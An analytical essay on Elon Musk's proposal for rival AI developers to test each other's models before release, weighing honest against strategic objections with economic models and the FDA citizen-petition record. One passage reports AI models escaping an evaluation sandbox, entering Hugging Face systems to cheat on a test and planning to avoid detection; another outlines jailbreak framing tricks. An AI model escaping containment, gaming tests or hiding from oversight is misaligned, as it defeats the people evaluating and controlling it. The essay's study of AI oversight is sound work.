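# Would rival AI developers review each other's models honestly, or use the review to delay them?

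## What review by rival developers would involve

In cross-lab review, one AI company tests a competitor's model before or after it goes on sale. In July 2026 and again in September, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, proposed that the leading developers do this for one another before major releases. Developers know how such models fail, and they have strong reason to look for faults in a rival's product. They also have a reason to report faults that don't exist or exaggerate small ones, because having to answer a complaint delays the competitor's release. It is therefore an open question whether review by rivals would mostly reveal real hazards or mostly delay competitors.

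### Musk's proposal

Musk set out the plan in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (July 23, 2026). The leading companies would hold a call every week or two about safety and security. Before any of them released a model "far more intelligent than anything that already exists", its competitors would get a week or two to test it. They would use an API, the interface that lets outside software send requests to a model running on its developer's computers, so a reviewing lab (the competitor that does the testing) would see the model's answers and little else. If the reviewing labs thought a model was very dangerous and its developer was doing nothing about it, they would alert the American or Chinese government, which could then limit the release.

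Musk wants rivals rather than officials to review models because he doubts that an official without deep technical understanding can tell whether a model should be released, and he thinks that "competitors can keep each other honest" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). His example was Amazon, which had warned the White House about an Anthropic model earlier in the year.

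In the Chinese transcript accompanying 赵's *马斯克最新访谈*, Musk also says that rivals will not hesitate to call for a competitor's model to be released later, and he counts this as a reason to think the incentives work. His remark gives reason to expect that rivals will speak up, but not that they will do so only when the model is dangerous, and he offered The Economist nothing else on that point.

On September 14 Musk made the case again by video link to the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists the companies he had in mind as xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese developers. He had already told The Economist that the plan should probably cover the Chinese companies. He said developers should stop "grading your own homework" and let competitors grade it. He acknowledged that Congress might one day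 create a regulator, but saw no need to wait for one.

Accounts of the September version differ on whose tests the companies would use. Abdullahi describes a shared "test harness", one set of safety evaluations that every company could run on the others' systems. 李's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, which includes an edited Chinese transcript of the talk, reports that each company would bring its own testing tools and that Musk would like the companies to make them open-source. The choice affects how easily anyone can check a complaint. With a shared set, the developer can rerun the test that its rival says it failed, but developers will train their models to pass a known set, which also worries Musk. Private tests are harder to prepare for and more likely to find something the developer missed, but a complaint would then rest on a test that only a competitor has.

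Interviewers asked him both times whether companies would fear for their secrets. In July he answered that a week of API access is not the same as handing over the model. In September he added that the developer would have logs that would show any attempt at distillation, which is training one's own model on a rival's answers to copy its abilities. That seems a fair answer about copying, but a reviewing lab would still learn, just by taking part, what its competitor is about to launch and how good it is. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all released new models in the month before the July interview, so a week or two of warning would have some value.

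None of the other companies had agreed to the plan. Musk said in July that he had suggested it to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and would raise it with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hassabis has his own proposal for a standards body, one of several listed in Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Musk was on worse terms with Sam Altman of OpenAI, whom he was fighting in court and on social media. Aristegui Noticias' *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026) reported that by September Amodei, Altman and Hassabis were all calling for slower development, and Musk had publicly said that Amodei was right. Musk then explained that he meant Amodei's view of the danger, not any particular plan for regulation.

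### What a reviewing lab would look for

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Musk's July version covered only models well beyond anything already available, so somebody would have to decide which releases qualify. The developer knows most about its own model but has a reason to call it a modest improvement.

Developers use safeguards such as training, filters and monitoring to stop such a model from helping with dangerous requests, like breaking into a company's network. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. For instance, a user might present the request as fiction or split it into pieces that each look harmless.

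The remedy for a hazard depends on whether it lies in the model's safeguards or in its abilities. If a reviewing lab finds a jailbreak, the developer can often block it with a better filter and release the model soon after. If the lab finds that the model is extremely good at breaking into computers, no quick patch will remove that ability, and the developer can only restrict who gets the model or rely on its safeguards. Anthropic at first refused to release Mythos to the public because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software.

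Before a model is released, testers check it for both kinds of hazard. They send it many dangerous requests, count how often it complies, and then try jailbreaks. To learn what the model could do if its safeguards failed, they need a version with the safeguards switched off, which an ordinary API account does not provide. Many models now also work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools. Testers give these models a goal in a sandbox (a computing environment cut off from the internet) and watch how they pursue it.

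This last kind of test can itself go wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sandbox during an internal evaluation and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Musk told the All-In Summit that OpenAI took a week to notice. The incident strongly supports his argument for outside testers, but it fits his timetable badly, because a review that opens a week or two before launch could easily come after an accident during a company's own testing. Musk also pointed out that the agents' "thinking traces", the working that a model writes out before it acts, included plans to avoid detection. Companies commonly hide or shorten these traces when they sell access through an API, so an honest reviewing lab with ordinary API access might have missed the most worrying evidence.

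Some models have open weights, so anyone can download them, change them and run them. Nobody can recall such a model after release, so a review can prevent harm only before then. This applies to Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came out in July and that Axios places at the frontier. If customers can reach a model only through its developer's servers, the developer can tighten the safeguards or cut off access later, so a hazard that a reviewer finds a month after launch is still worth reporting.

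### What the companies share already

The closest existing arrangement is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI voluntarily exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. As Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, the members do not share unreleased models with one another, and xAI is not a member. So one member might tell the others about a jailbreak that works on many models, but none of them could test it on a competitor's unreleased model.

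Governments have seen models earlier than rival developers have. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to give the government voluntary oversight of unreleased models. OpenAI previewed the capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol to officials before launch but said it did not expect such previews to become standard. The nearest precedent between rivals is from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models after release. A 2026 agreement between the two has lapsed. Musk is asking the Forum's members to do something with a company outside the Forum that they do not do even among themselves.

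### Four powers a reviewer could have

In the September version, competitors would be "raising the alarm if they see concerns". The effect of the review depends on who hears the alarm and what happens next. An objection here means a reviewing lab's statement that a model has a hazard that the developer should fix, disclose or keep from release. A lab that makes an objection could have any of four powers.

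The reviewing lab could *advise privately*, telling the developer what it found and leaving the developer to decide what to do. A false objection does little harm here, because some engineers spend a day or two trying to reproduce the problem and nobody outside hears of it. But a true objection may also achieve little, since a developer with a launch date can ignore it.

The reviewing lab could *publish* its objection. The developer could still release the model, but it may prefer to wait once customers, journalists and investors know about the objection. Other experts can check the claim if the reviewing lab gives enough detail to repeat the test. If the claim is about a jailbreak, though, attackers could use the same detail, so a responsible lab would withhold some of it. Readers would then have to take a competitor's word for how bad the problem is.

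It could *refer the matter to an authority*, such as a government department with legal power over the release. The delay would then depend on how fast the authority works and whether it asks the company to wait in the meantime. This is a particular problem for Musk's version, in which rivals do the reviewing because officials cannot judge a frontier model by themselves. Officials who receive a referral would have to make that judgment, and the most readily available expert would be the competitor that made the complaint.

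Finally, the reviewer could *trigger a hold*, which stops the release until somebody rules on the objection. If a ruling takes three weeks, a baseless objection would hold up the release for those three weeks, just as a sound one would.

Under Musk's July plan, the reviewing labs would advise the developer privately and go to a government only if the developer failed to address the danger. These powers are fairly mild, but the reviewing lab would be the first to judge whether the developer was addressing the danger, so a lab that wanted to cause trouble could call almost any fix inadequate. The week or two of early access would also add a short wait before every major launch, unless developers let their rivals in while they were still finishing their own tests.

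### The argument for rival review

Set out in steps, the case for letting rivals review each other needs four premises:

1. Rivals have the skill to find hazards in each other's models.
2. They have a motive to look.
3. They will report truthfully what they find.
4. Only true reports will cause delay.

Musk argued directly that rival developers have the skill and motive to test each other's models. The claim about skill looks strong, though a skilled tester with poor access will still miss things. The claim about motive is plausible but less certain than he made it sound, because testing a rival's model takes staff and computing power that a lab could use for its own, and a lab whose next model is due for review in a month may not want to provoke its rivals.

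Having the motive and skill to find hazards doesn't ensure that a rival lab will report truthfully. If a lab looks for hazards because it wants a competitor to struggle, a false report that people believe serves it as well as a true one. Skill may even make this worse, since an expert can write a more convincing false report than an amateur.

Whether only true reports cause delay depends on which powers the reviewing lab has. If it can only advise in private, the premise is nearly correct, because a developer can ignore a report that it knows to be wrong. If an objection triggers a hold, the premise is false, and the damage depends on how quickly somebody throws out the bad objections. A lab that gains no delay from a false report also has much less reason to write one. But an honest lab can still misread a test, and its mistake would hold up a release as effectively as a lie. Competitors'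 objections in other industries, and the few cases in AI, are evidence on all four premises, especially the last two.

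## Honest and strategic objections, and what each pays a rival

An *honest objection* is one that the reviewing lab believes and would raise even if it delayed nobody, though the lab can be wrong. A *strategic objection* is one that the lab raises, times or inflates for the sake of the delay, but its content may still be true. Anyone judging an objection therefore has to assess whether the hazard is real and serious separately from the lab's motive. Somebody deciding whether a model should go on sale this week mostly needs to know about the hazard, while somebody designing the review also has to consider motive, because it determines what sort of objections labs will raise next year.

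### Four awkward cases

Suppose a lab has two weeks to review a competitor's model before its launch on day 14. On day 2, the lab finds a jailbreak that makes the model produce working attack code, and the developer will need 14 days to fix it. If the lab reports the jailbreak immediately, the launch slips by two days. If it waits until day 13, the launch slips by 13 days. The flaw is real and serious either way, and the lab might well have reported it even with nothing to gain, but then it wouldn't have waited. The timing makes the objection strategic. The developer still has to fix the flaw, because dismissing the objection to punish the lab for reporting late would put a dangerous model on sale.

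Or suppose a lab gets the model to explain how a common type of malware works, which any computer security textbook also explains, and reports that the model "assists cyberattacks". The transcript is genuine and anyone can reproduce it, but the report exaggerates how serious it is. The objection is strategic if the lab would have sent the developer only a one-line note had no launch been planned that month. Outsiders can easily miss this kind of exaggeration because they are likely to check the transcript, which is accurate.

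Self-interest can also bias a lab's reviewers without their noticing. Testers who have believed for years that their own company is the careful one might see a rival's agent delete a log file during a test and conclude that it was hiding its tracks, when they would have called the same behavior in their own model a bug. They believe what they write and would write it even if it delayed nobody, so their objection is honest by the definition above. The definition is weak here because it excludes only calculated objections, not biased ones. A better check is to run the same test on the reviewing lab's own model and look at how the lab has described the result. Threatening a penalty would do little, since these testers don't think they are exaggerating.

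Finally, a tester might set up a sandbox badly, see the model get out of it, and report an escape. A week later, the developer shows that the tester had left the network connection open. The tester's objection was honest but wrong. If the process punishes such mistakes heavily, labs will keep their doubts to themselves, and labs that expect reviews of their own models already have a motive to stay silent.

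### What an outsider can check

Motive is hard to observe because it depends on what a lab would have done in a situation that never arose. The companies' public statements don't settle it. When the heads of several American labs called for slower development in September 2026, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) concluded that they had "an ulterior motive - maintaining market dominance". The Chinese newspaper's evidence was that the same companies were still speeding up on computing power, new models and preparations to sell shares. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, pointed out that the American labs were warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models cut into their commercial edge. Both are probably right that the labs stood to gain. But labs that sincerely believed their own warnings would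 have stood to gain just as much, so the coincidence does little to tell the two apart. (A Chinese state newspaper has an interest in the question as well.)

Companies' spending is somewhat better evidence of their motives than their announcements. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, on the "long history" of technology companies saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to achieve the opposite. His example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require. Even if Bores is right, a company's general habits are weak evidence of whether a particular objection is honest. A company may also have more than one motive. A safety researcher could write up a flaw out of real concern, and an executive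 could then choose when to send it for strategic reasons.

An outsider can do much better at judging an objection's truth, seriousness and timing. Someone else can check whether a jailbreak works by running it again. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a useful objection includes how often the attack succeeded in, say, 50 attempts, not just one alarming transcript. An expert in the relevant field can judge how serious the problem is by comparing the jailbroken model's answer with what a search engine or a model already on sale would provide.

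The developer's logs can help show whether the reviewing lab delayed its report. Musk mentioned them as protection against copying, but they would also record the day the lab first received the dangerous answer. They wouldn't record when a person read it, and automated tests can produce thousands of transcripts, so a two-day gap before the report means little, though an eleven-day gap would need explaining. None of these checks reveals a motive directly, a difficulty courts also face when deciding whether a lawsuit is a sham, but together they make most strategic behavior harder to get away with.

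### When an objection pays

A rival that cares only about money gains by objecting when

chance of delay × weeks of delay × gain per week > cost of objecting + expected penalty

The reviewing lab's expected penalty is the chance that somebody catches and punishes it, multiplied by the size of the punishment, including any loss of credibility. The lab can lengthen a delay by withholding a flaw until launch week, or make a delay more likely by exaggerating a trivial flaw.

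The gain per week comes from the opening that one developer's delay gives the others. Experts quoted by Fortune (2026) said this is why no company can credibly slow down alone. The gain is hard to quantify, but Anthropic's revenue gives a sense of scale. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to the end of September 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. A rival would get only a small part of that by delaying a launch, because the developer's older models would stay on sale.

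The other inputs here are all assumptions: that each week of delay costs a developer of Anthropic's size 3% of its weekly revenue, or $39 million; that a third of this, $13 million, goes to the reviewing lab; and that the lab keeps 40% of its share after the cost of serving the new customers. On these assumptions, the lab gains $5.2 million for each week of delay. The 3% looks reasonable next to Anthropic's growth, since its average weekly revenue rose by about $415 million between the second quarter and the third, or roughly $32 million per week. The 40% is close to what Anthropic keeps after computing and infrastructure. Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026) puts those at 58% of revenue, which leaves 42% before other costs. Some of that computing presumably goes to research, so the margin on an extra customer may be higher.

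The table uses $5.2 million a week for each of the four powers a reviewing lab could have. The chances, the weeks, and the $0.5 million cost of testing the model and writing the objection are also assumptions.

| What the reviewing lab can do | Chance of delay | Weeks of delay | Expected gain | After the cost of objecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise the developer privately | 2% | 1 | $0.1 million | –$0.4 million |
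| Publish the objection | 20% | 1 | $1.0 million | $0.5 million |
| Refer it to an authority | 30% | 3 | $4.7 million | $4.2 million |
| Trigger a hold | 100% | 3 | $15.6 million | $15.1 million |

A penalty would have to be large to cancel these gains. If a lab that refers a false objection to an authority has a 10% chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $42 million to deter it. For a lab that can trigger a hold, the figure is $151 million. (Shorter deadlines would also help, by cutting the weeks of delay.)

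The dollar figures could easily be off by a factor of ten. They may be too low, because a customer who signs with a rival during a delay could be worth far more than those few weeks of sales. Caijing gives Anthropic's net revenue retention as about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. On the other hand, many customers would wait for the new model. The reviewing lab also bears the whole cost of objecting while other competitors get two thirds of the diverted sales, so each lab would rather another one objected. The ranking of the four powers seems more reliable than the dollar figures.

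An honest objection earns a lab at least as much money as a strategic one, and probably more, because a true claim is more likely to survive checking and less likely to lead to a penalty. So a lab's profit from an objection is poor evidence that it acted in bad faith. An objection that hurts the lab that raises it, such as a report of a jailbreak that also works on its own models, is much better evidence of good faith.

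### How much an objection tells a decider

Suppose that 10% of new models have a serious hazard, and that rivals object to 80% of those. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are hazardous and rivals object to 80 of them. If they also object to half of the 900 safe models, they make another 450 objections, all of them wrong. Only 80 of the 530 objections are right, or about 15%. If instead they object to 5% of the safe models, they make 45 wrong objections, and 80 out of 125 are right, or 64%. In general, with a share *h* of models hazardous, objections to a share *d* of the hazardous ones and a share *f* of the safe ones,

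share of objections that are right = *hd* ÷ (*hd* + (1 – *h*)*f*)

Before hearing from rivals, a decider would put the chance of a serious hazard at 10%. An objection from the rivals who object to half of all safe models raises that only to 15%, so it is weak evidence. An objection from the more careful rivals raises it to 64%.

An objection with a 15% chance of being right can still justify holding the model. Holding it makes sense if releasing a hazardous model would do more than about six times as much harm as delaying a safe one (450 wrong objections against 80 right ones). A model that could help someone attack a power grid seems to exceed that threshold easily. But a cautious decider is also the easiest to exploit, since a rival can get a delay with a weak objection.

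A poor record doesn't prove bad faith, either. If only 1% of models have a serious hazard, the careful rivals who object to 5% of safe models will be right just 14% of the time, about as often as the trigger-happy rivals in the first example. How often a lab objects distinguishes the two groups better, since the careful rivals would object to about 6% of all models and the trigger-happy ones to 53%.

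A decider who hears from the same lab many times can learn how far to trust it. *A Theory of Advocates* models a planner who takes advice from a biased source over a series of decisions, and finds that the planner's learning removes part of the source's incentive to mislead.

 

With the percentages above, that learning could be quick. Rivals that object too readily would get four objections in a row wrong about half the time, and careful ones less than 2% of the time. But it is often impossible to establish afterwards who was right. If the developer adds a filter and then launches, nobody finds out whether the original version would have done any harm. A lab could also behave well for a year and then use its credibility to object strategically to the one launch that threatens it most.

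The share of safe models that draw an objection depends on how much rivals gain by objecting. When labs gain a lot from false objections, they make more of them. A sensible decision-maker then takes each one less seriously, so the chance that an objection causes a delay falls until false objections no longer benefit the labs. An automatic hold removes this correction, because every objection causes a delay however often the lab making it has been wrong.

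### Raising a competitor's costs

A company can profit from hurting a competitor without driving it out of business. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares raising a competitor's costs with predatory pricing. A company that uses predatory pricing sells at a loss until its competitor gives up, hoping to charge more later, and a large company loses money faster than its small victim. A company that raises its competitor's costs doesn't have to take these losses. The competitor cuts its output, and the company can raise its own price or take more of the market right away. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard, which may shut out rivals while costing the company behind it almost nothing. An objection to a model's release is attractive for the same reason, since a few weeks of staff time at one company can cost another company weeks of sales.

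Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones that take the market price as given. The dominant firm sells whatever customers want beyond what the small firms supply. If it does something that raises the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), they supply less and the price goes up. The move pays if the price rises by more than the dominant firm's own average cost does. With the dominant firm's output unchanged,

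price rise = rise in the small firms' marginal cost ÷ (1 + *e* ÷ ((1 – *s*) × *k*))

where *s* is the dominant firm's market share, and *e* and *k* are the percentages by which customers' demand falls and the small firms' supply grows when the price rises by 1%. Take a market share of 40%, with *e* at 1 and *k* at 2. Adding $1 to the small firms' costs then raises the price by about 55 cents, so the move pays as long as it adds less than 55 cents to the dominant firm's own unit cost.

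Frontier AI has several large developers and no single dominant one, so it doesn't fit this model well. The poor fit matters less because *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) found that such tactics don't necessarily require market power in the classical sense, or the victim's exit. A delay keeps a product off the market without raising the cost of each answer, but like a higher unit cost, it pushes prices up. Nolan reports that price cuts introduced with new model versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A rival that holds up a launch may therefore put off a price cut that it would have had to match.

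Salop and Scheffman also considered the effect on customers. If a tactic raises costs and prices without making the product more attractive, the public loses. If it makes customers want the product more, someone has to weigh that benefit against the higher price. A rival may profit from the delay whether or not its objection is true, but only a true objection can also produce a safer model. They add that a measure that raises every firm's costs equally can raise the industry's profits if newcomers can't easily enter and customers have few alternatives. So a review that slowed all the big developers might suit them, even if none singled out a competitor.

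### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call messages *cheap talk* when they are free to send and the listener can't verify them. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender with information that a receiver needs to make a decision, when the two want somewhat different decisions. They found that the sender reports only a rough range in which the truth lies, and that the report can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer.

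For example, suppose a model needs between 0 and 100 days of extra safety work, with every number equally likely. The reviewing lab knows the number. The decider wants to impose exactly that delay, but the lab always wants 10 days more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the delay it wants and the delay imposed. If the decider believed exact figures, the lab would add 10 to every one, so the decider can't believe them. The lab can credibly report only whether the number is below or above 30. The decider then imposes 15 days for "below" and 65 for "above", the average of each range. When the true number is exactly 30, the lab wants 40 days, which is equally far from 15 and 65. It therefore prefers 15 for any lower number and 65 for any higher one, so it has no reason to misreport. If the lab wanted 25 extra days or more, the decider would learn nothing from its reports.

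MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes explain that talk can reveal everything when sender and receiver want the same thing, but conveys no information when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. A reviewing lab falls between these extremes because it gains from a competitor's delay but would also suffer if an AI disaster killed people or led to a public backlash. Its interests are closest to the decision-maker's when the hazard is catastrophic, and furthest from them when the hazard is modest and the launch is important.

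The cheap-talk result assumes that the message takes no effort or money to send and can't be verified, and that the receiver knows roughly how biased the sender is. A bare statement that a model is "very dangerous" fits the assumption about the message. The assumption about the receiver is doubtful, because an official may have little idea how much a week of delay is worth to a particular lab. Most objections would come with some test results, however, and the cheap-talk model understates how much an official could learn from those objections.

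### Claims that somebody can check

At the opposite extreme, a party can hide evidence but can't fake it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats this and cheap talk as the two ends of a continuum, and AI test claims can be placed along it. A jailbreak that others can rerun is near the checkable end. A claim about what a model could do with its safeguards off is harder to check, because the result depends on how hard the tester tried and the checker needs special access. A prediction that a model would deceive its users in some rare situation is closer to cheap talk, and two competent testers could disagree about it in good faith.

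Paul Milgrom and John Roberts worked out in 1986 when interested parties will still inform a decider. Their argument, which Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) summarize in *Sequential Advocacy*, depends on whether the decider draws conclusions from silence. Suppose a developer has a safety score from 1 (alarming) to 5 (clean), and must either show the true score or stay silent. Developers with a 5 will show it. A sophisticated decider will then assume that a silent developer has at most a 4, so developers with a 4 will want to show theirs too, and so on down the scale. In the end only developers with a 1 have no reason to show their score, and the decider can infer it from their silence. A less sophisticated decider learns only what it is shown. Opposed parties help such a decider, because the developer will present the good results and the rival will present the bad ones.

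This supports Musk's idea more than anything in the cheap-talk model does. It also suggests his doubts about officials are only partly relevant. An official needs technical help to rerun a jailbreak, but can wonder why a developer left out its agent tests, or why a rival waited eleven days, without knowing anything about AI.

But this argument assumes that the parties already have the evidence. A rival that can't see a model's thinking traces can't present them, and an unsophisticated decider will never hear about them. The decider must also be able to check the evidence. A lab that withholds attack details from the public could still show them privately to a neutral decider (a person or body with no stake in either company).

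More reviewers won't necessarily solve the problem. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when disclosing checkable information takes effort or money, each party may reveal less because it expects others to reveal something. Adding an informed party can, under some conditions, leave the decision-maker worse off. Writing up a hazard so that others can reproduce it takes work, so five reviewing labs could each leave that work to the other four.

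### Paying each side to search

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that two opposed advocates may do more to find evidence for a decider than one impartial investigator would. As Beniers and colleagues explain, the decider can't easily write a contract that pays for good information, so it pays according to the decision that follows. A single investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides doesn't change the decision, and so earns no more than one who finds nothing.

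Suppose searching either side of a question costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of finding evidence. An investigator who searches one side has a 30% chance of changing the decision. If she searches both, she changes it only when she finds evidence on exactly one side, which happens 42% of the time. Her second search adds 12 percentage points, so the decider must offer her about $8.3 million for a changed decision to make that search worthwhile, and pays $3.5 million on average. With two advocates, each wins when she finds evidence and the other doesn't, which happens 21% of the time. A prize of about $4.8 million is enough for each of them, and the decider pays $2 million on average for the same two searches. *Partisan Advocates* extends the comparison to contracts that do pay for information, and according to its abstract, partisans still cost less to hire than impartial agents.

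In cross-lab review, the developer would argue for release and the rival would argue for delay, because the rival would benefit from the delay itself. This incentive is probably the best theoretical argument for having competitors do the testing. Nobody has to pay them, and they want to find problems the developer would prefer to overlook.

The order of the searches also matters. Beniers and colleagues extended the model to two periods and found that when both advocates search at once, early evidence for one side can discourage the other from continuing unless the decider pays extra. Searching one after the other avoids some of that expense, but either the decision takes longer or the advocates collect less information. A rival that read the developer's safety report before starting its review would know where to look, but the developer would have to wait for the review to finish.

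AI testing differs from the model in three ways that matter more than the order. First, the market sets the prizes, whereas the decider in the model sets them and can keep them just large enough to cover the cost of searching. In the example of a referral to an authority, a lab spends $0.5 million for an expected gain of $4.7 million, far more than it needs to make testing worthwhile. Second, a reviewing lab can forge and conceal evidence to some extent, while the advocates in the model can do neither. Third, an automatic hold gives the lab its prize whether or not it has found anything, while the decision in the model changes only when an advocate produces evidence.

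## Competitors' petitions against generic drugs

American drug companies have objected to competitors' products before launch for decades, and researchers have counted the outcomes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve a drug before anyone can sell it. While the agency decides, anyone can send it a *citizen petition*, a formal request to take or refrain from some action, such as requiring an extra test. Universities, doctors and hospitals file some of these, but most come from makers of brand-name drugs, and more than three quarters of those makers' petitions target generic copies. Of the four powers a reviewing lab could have, petitioning is closest to referring the matter to an authority, although petitions have sometimes worked more like a hold.

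### What a month of delay is worth

A generic contains the same active ingredient as the brand-name drug, in the same dose. Before 1984, its maker had to run its own long and expensive trials, and couldn't start until the brand's patent ran out because testing infringed the patent. That year Congress passed the Hatch-Waxman Act, which lets a generic maker test during the patent term and rely on the brand's studies of safety and effectiveness. The maker still has to show that its version is *bioequivalent*, meaning it delivers about the same amount of the drug into the blood, at about the same rate, as the brand.

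Carrier and Wander (2012), in *Citizen Petitions*, report that the first generic costs 5% to 25% less than the brand on average. A second generic lowers the price to about half the brand's, and six or more lower it to a quarter. The brand loses between 45% and 90% of its market share within a year, partly because most states let pharmacists supply the generic when a doctor has prescribed the brand.

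A drug company can profit from petitioning against a generic even if its objections are wrong and it expects to lose. If a drug brings in $50 million a month and generics would cut that by 60%, each month of delay is worth $30 million in sales, most of it profit because pills usually cost little to make. A petition that costs $500,000 to prepare (a guess) would then pay for itself with about a 1-in-60 chance of delaying the generic by one month.

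A brand-name drug maker that delays a generic keeps nearly all the sales the generic would have taken. An AI developer that delayed a rival's model would probably gain less from each week of delay, because it would share the diverted customers with other competitors. So the drug record may show how companies behave when they have a stronger incentive to delay rivals than AI developers reviewing each other's models would have.

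### The rules Congress wrote against delay

At hearings held by the Senate's Special Committee on Aging in 2006, officials and industry representatives complained of long delays. The following year, Congress added section 505(q) to the drug law. The section covers petitions about a generic already waiting for approval. Its current text is in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*.

The FDA may not consider a petition unless the petitioner signs a certification under penalty of perjury. The petitioner must certify that the petition includes everything it relies on, along with representative data the petitioner knows of that count against its case. It must also give the date it first learned the facts and name anyone paying it to file. Anyone who submits more material later must declare that they didn't hold it back on purpose. A company that knew of a problem but waited until launch week to raise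 it would therefore have to disclose the earlier date or lie about it, though the section doesn't tell the FDA to reject a petition because the date is old.

The FDA considers the petition separately from the generic's application. It cannot delay approval because of the petition unless it decides that a delay is necessary to protect public health. If so, it has 30 days to tell the generic's maker about the delay, summarize the issues and ask for any data that would help settle them quickly.

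The FDA must take final action on the petition within 150 days and can't extend the deadline for any reason, even if the petitioner agrees. The FDA told Congress that a 2012 amendment shortened the limit from 180 days and extended the rules to petitions about biosimilars, which are near-copies of biological drugs. If the agency misses the deadline, the law treats it as having taken final action, without granting or denying the petition, and a company that objects to a generic can then go to court. Until the agency acts or the deadline passes, courts must dismiss any suit against it on the same issue.

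Another rule protects generic makers when a petition delays their approval. The first generic company to challenge a brand's patent can earn 180 days in which the FDA may not approve other generics, but it can forfeit them if its own application takes more than 30 months. The rule extends that limit by the whole time the petition was pending.

The FDA may deny a petition at any point if the petitioner's primary purpose is delay and the petition doesn't raise valid scientific or regulatory issues on its face. The FDA therefore can't use this power against a petitioner who wants delay but has a plausible argument. That seems right for patients, since a company that files to make money may still have found a real fault. But a large drug maker can nearly always pay someone to write a plausible argument, and the section sets no fine for a petition that turns out to be baseless.

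### How often petitions fail

In *Citizen Petitions*, Carrier and Wander looked at petitions from 2001 to 2010 and recorded who filed each one, whom it targeted and what the FDA decided. Carrier and Minniti did the same for every section 505(q) petition from 2011 to 2015 in a 2016 follow-up with the same main title. Brand-name companies filed 68% of the petitions in the earlier study and 92% in the later one.

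| Petitions | Granted | Denied |
|---|---|---|
| All in the 2001–2010 study | 19% | 81% |
| Brand makers against generics | 20% | 80% |
| Brand makers against other brands | 37% | 63% |
| Generic makers | 28% | 72% |
| Universities, doctors and other third parties | 0% | 100% |
| All section 505(q) petitions, 2011–2015 | 8% | 92% |
| Those of above-average length | 3% | 97% |
| Those filed within six months of a patent or exclusivity date | 2% | 98% |

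Section 505(q) didn't reduce petitioning at first. Carrier and Wander found that the average number of petitions rose from 27 a year before the law to 34 a year after, and that brand makers' petitions against generics rose from about 9 a year to about 16. The FDA granted 20% of these brand makers' petitions before the law and 19% after. If the certification and the threat of early denial had deterred the worst petitions, the share granted should have gone up.

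Carrier and Minniti compare their 8% with the earlier decade's 19%, but the 19% also includes petitions from generic makers and petitions against other brands. The 20% for brand makers' petitions against generics is a better comparison, and the drop from 20% to 8% is about as steep.

The average petition more than doubled in length over the five years. Carrier and Minniti think companies write long petitions to take up the FDA's time, which fits the 3% success rate. But complicated drugs also require longer arguments, and an honest petitioner might lose more often on a hard question.

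Timing is more suspicious. Bayer filed a petition about Mirena, a contraceptive device, one day before its patent expired. Teva filed eight petitions to hold off a generic version of Copaxone, its multiple sclerosis drug. In their abstract, Carrier and Minniti put the share of petitions filed within six months of a patent or exclusivity date at 39%. (Their introduction describes the 39% as a share of the brand products involved, which isn't quite the same.) If the abstract is right, the late petitions succeeded 2% of the time and all the others must have succeeded about 12% of the time:

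(8% – 0.39 × 2%) ÷ 0.61 ≈ 12%

### Why the official count shows almost no delay

The FDA must tell Congress every year how many approvals were delayed by petitions, and by how many days. It reported that petitions delayed none of its 802 approvals in fiscal 2022, which included 722 generics, 72 drugs approved through a related route that also draws on earlier studies, and eight biosimilars. The agency received only seven section 505(q) petitions that year.

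This seems inconsistent with companies paying for petitions that nearly always fail, unless they are wasting their money. The legal definition of a permissible delay partly explains the discrepancy. The FDA may delay a generic over a petition only if it finds that public health requires it, so reporting any other kind of delay would mean admitting that it broke the law. The count might leave out cases where officials waited to approve a generic until they had finished answering a petition, without ever deciding that they needed to wait.

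There is some evidence that the FDA has held back approvals of generics until it decided petitions about them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, has alleged that the FDA's practice was to resolve any relevant petition before approving a generic. Carrier and Minniti found six generics that the FDA approved on the day it denied a petition about them, and another 17 that it approved in the same month as the denial.

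The matching dates also have an innocent explanation. If the FDA finishes reviewing a generic in June and expects a competitor to sue, it makes sense to publish the answer to that competitor's petition along with the approval. In that case, the FDA held back its answer until the generic was ready, and the petition didn't delay the approval. An outsider could tell which happened only by knowing when the generic was otherwise ready, which the matching dates don't show.

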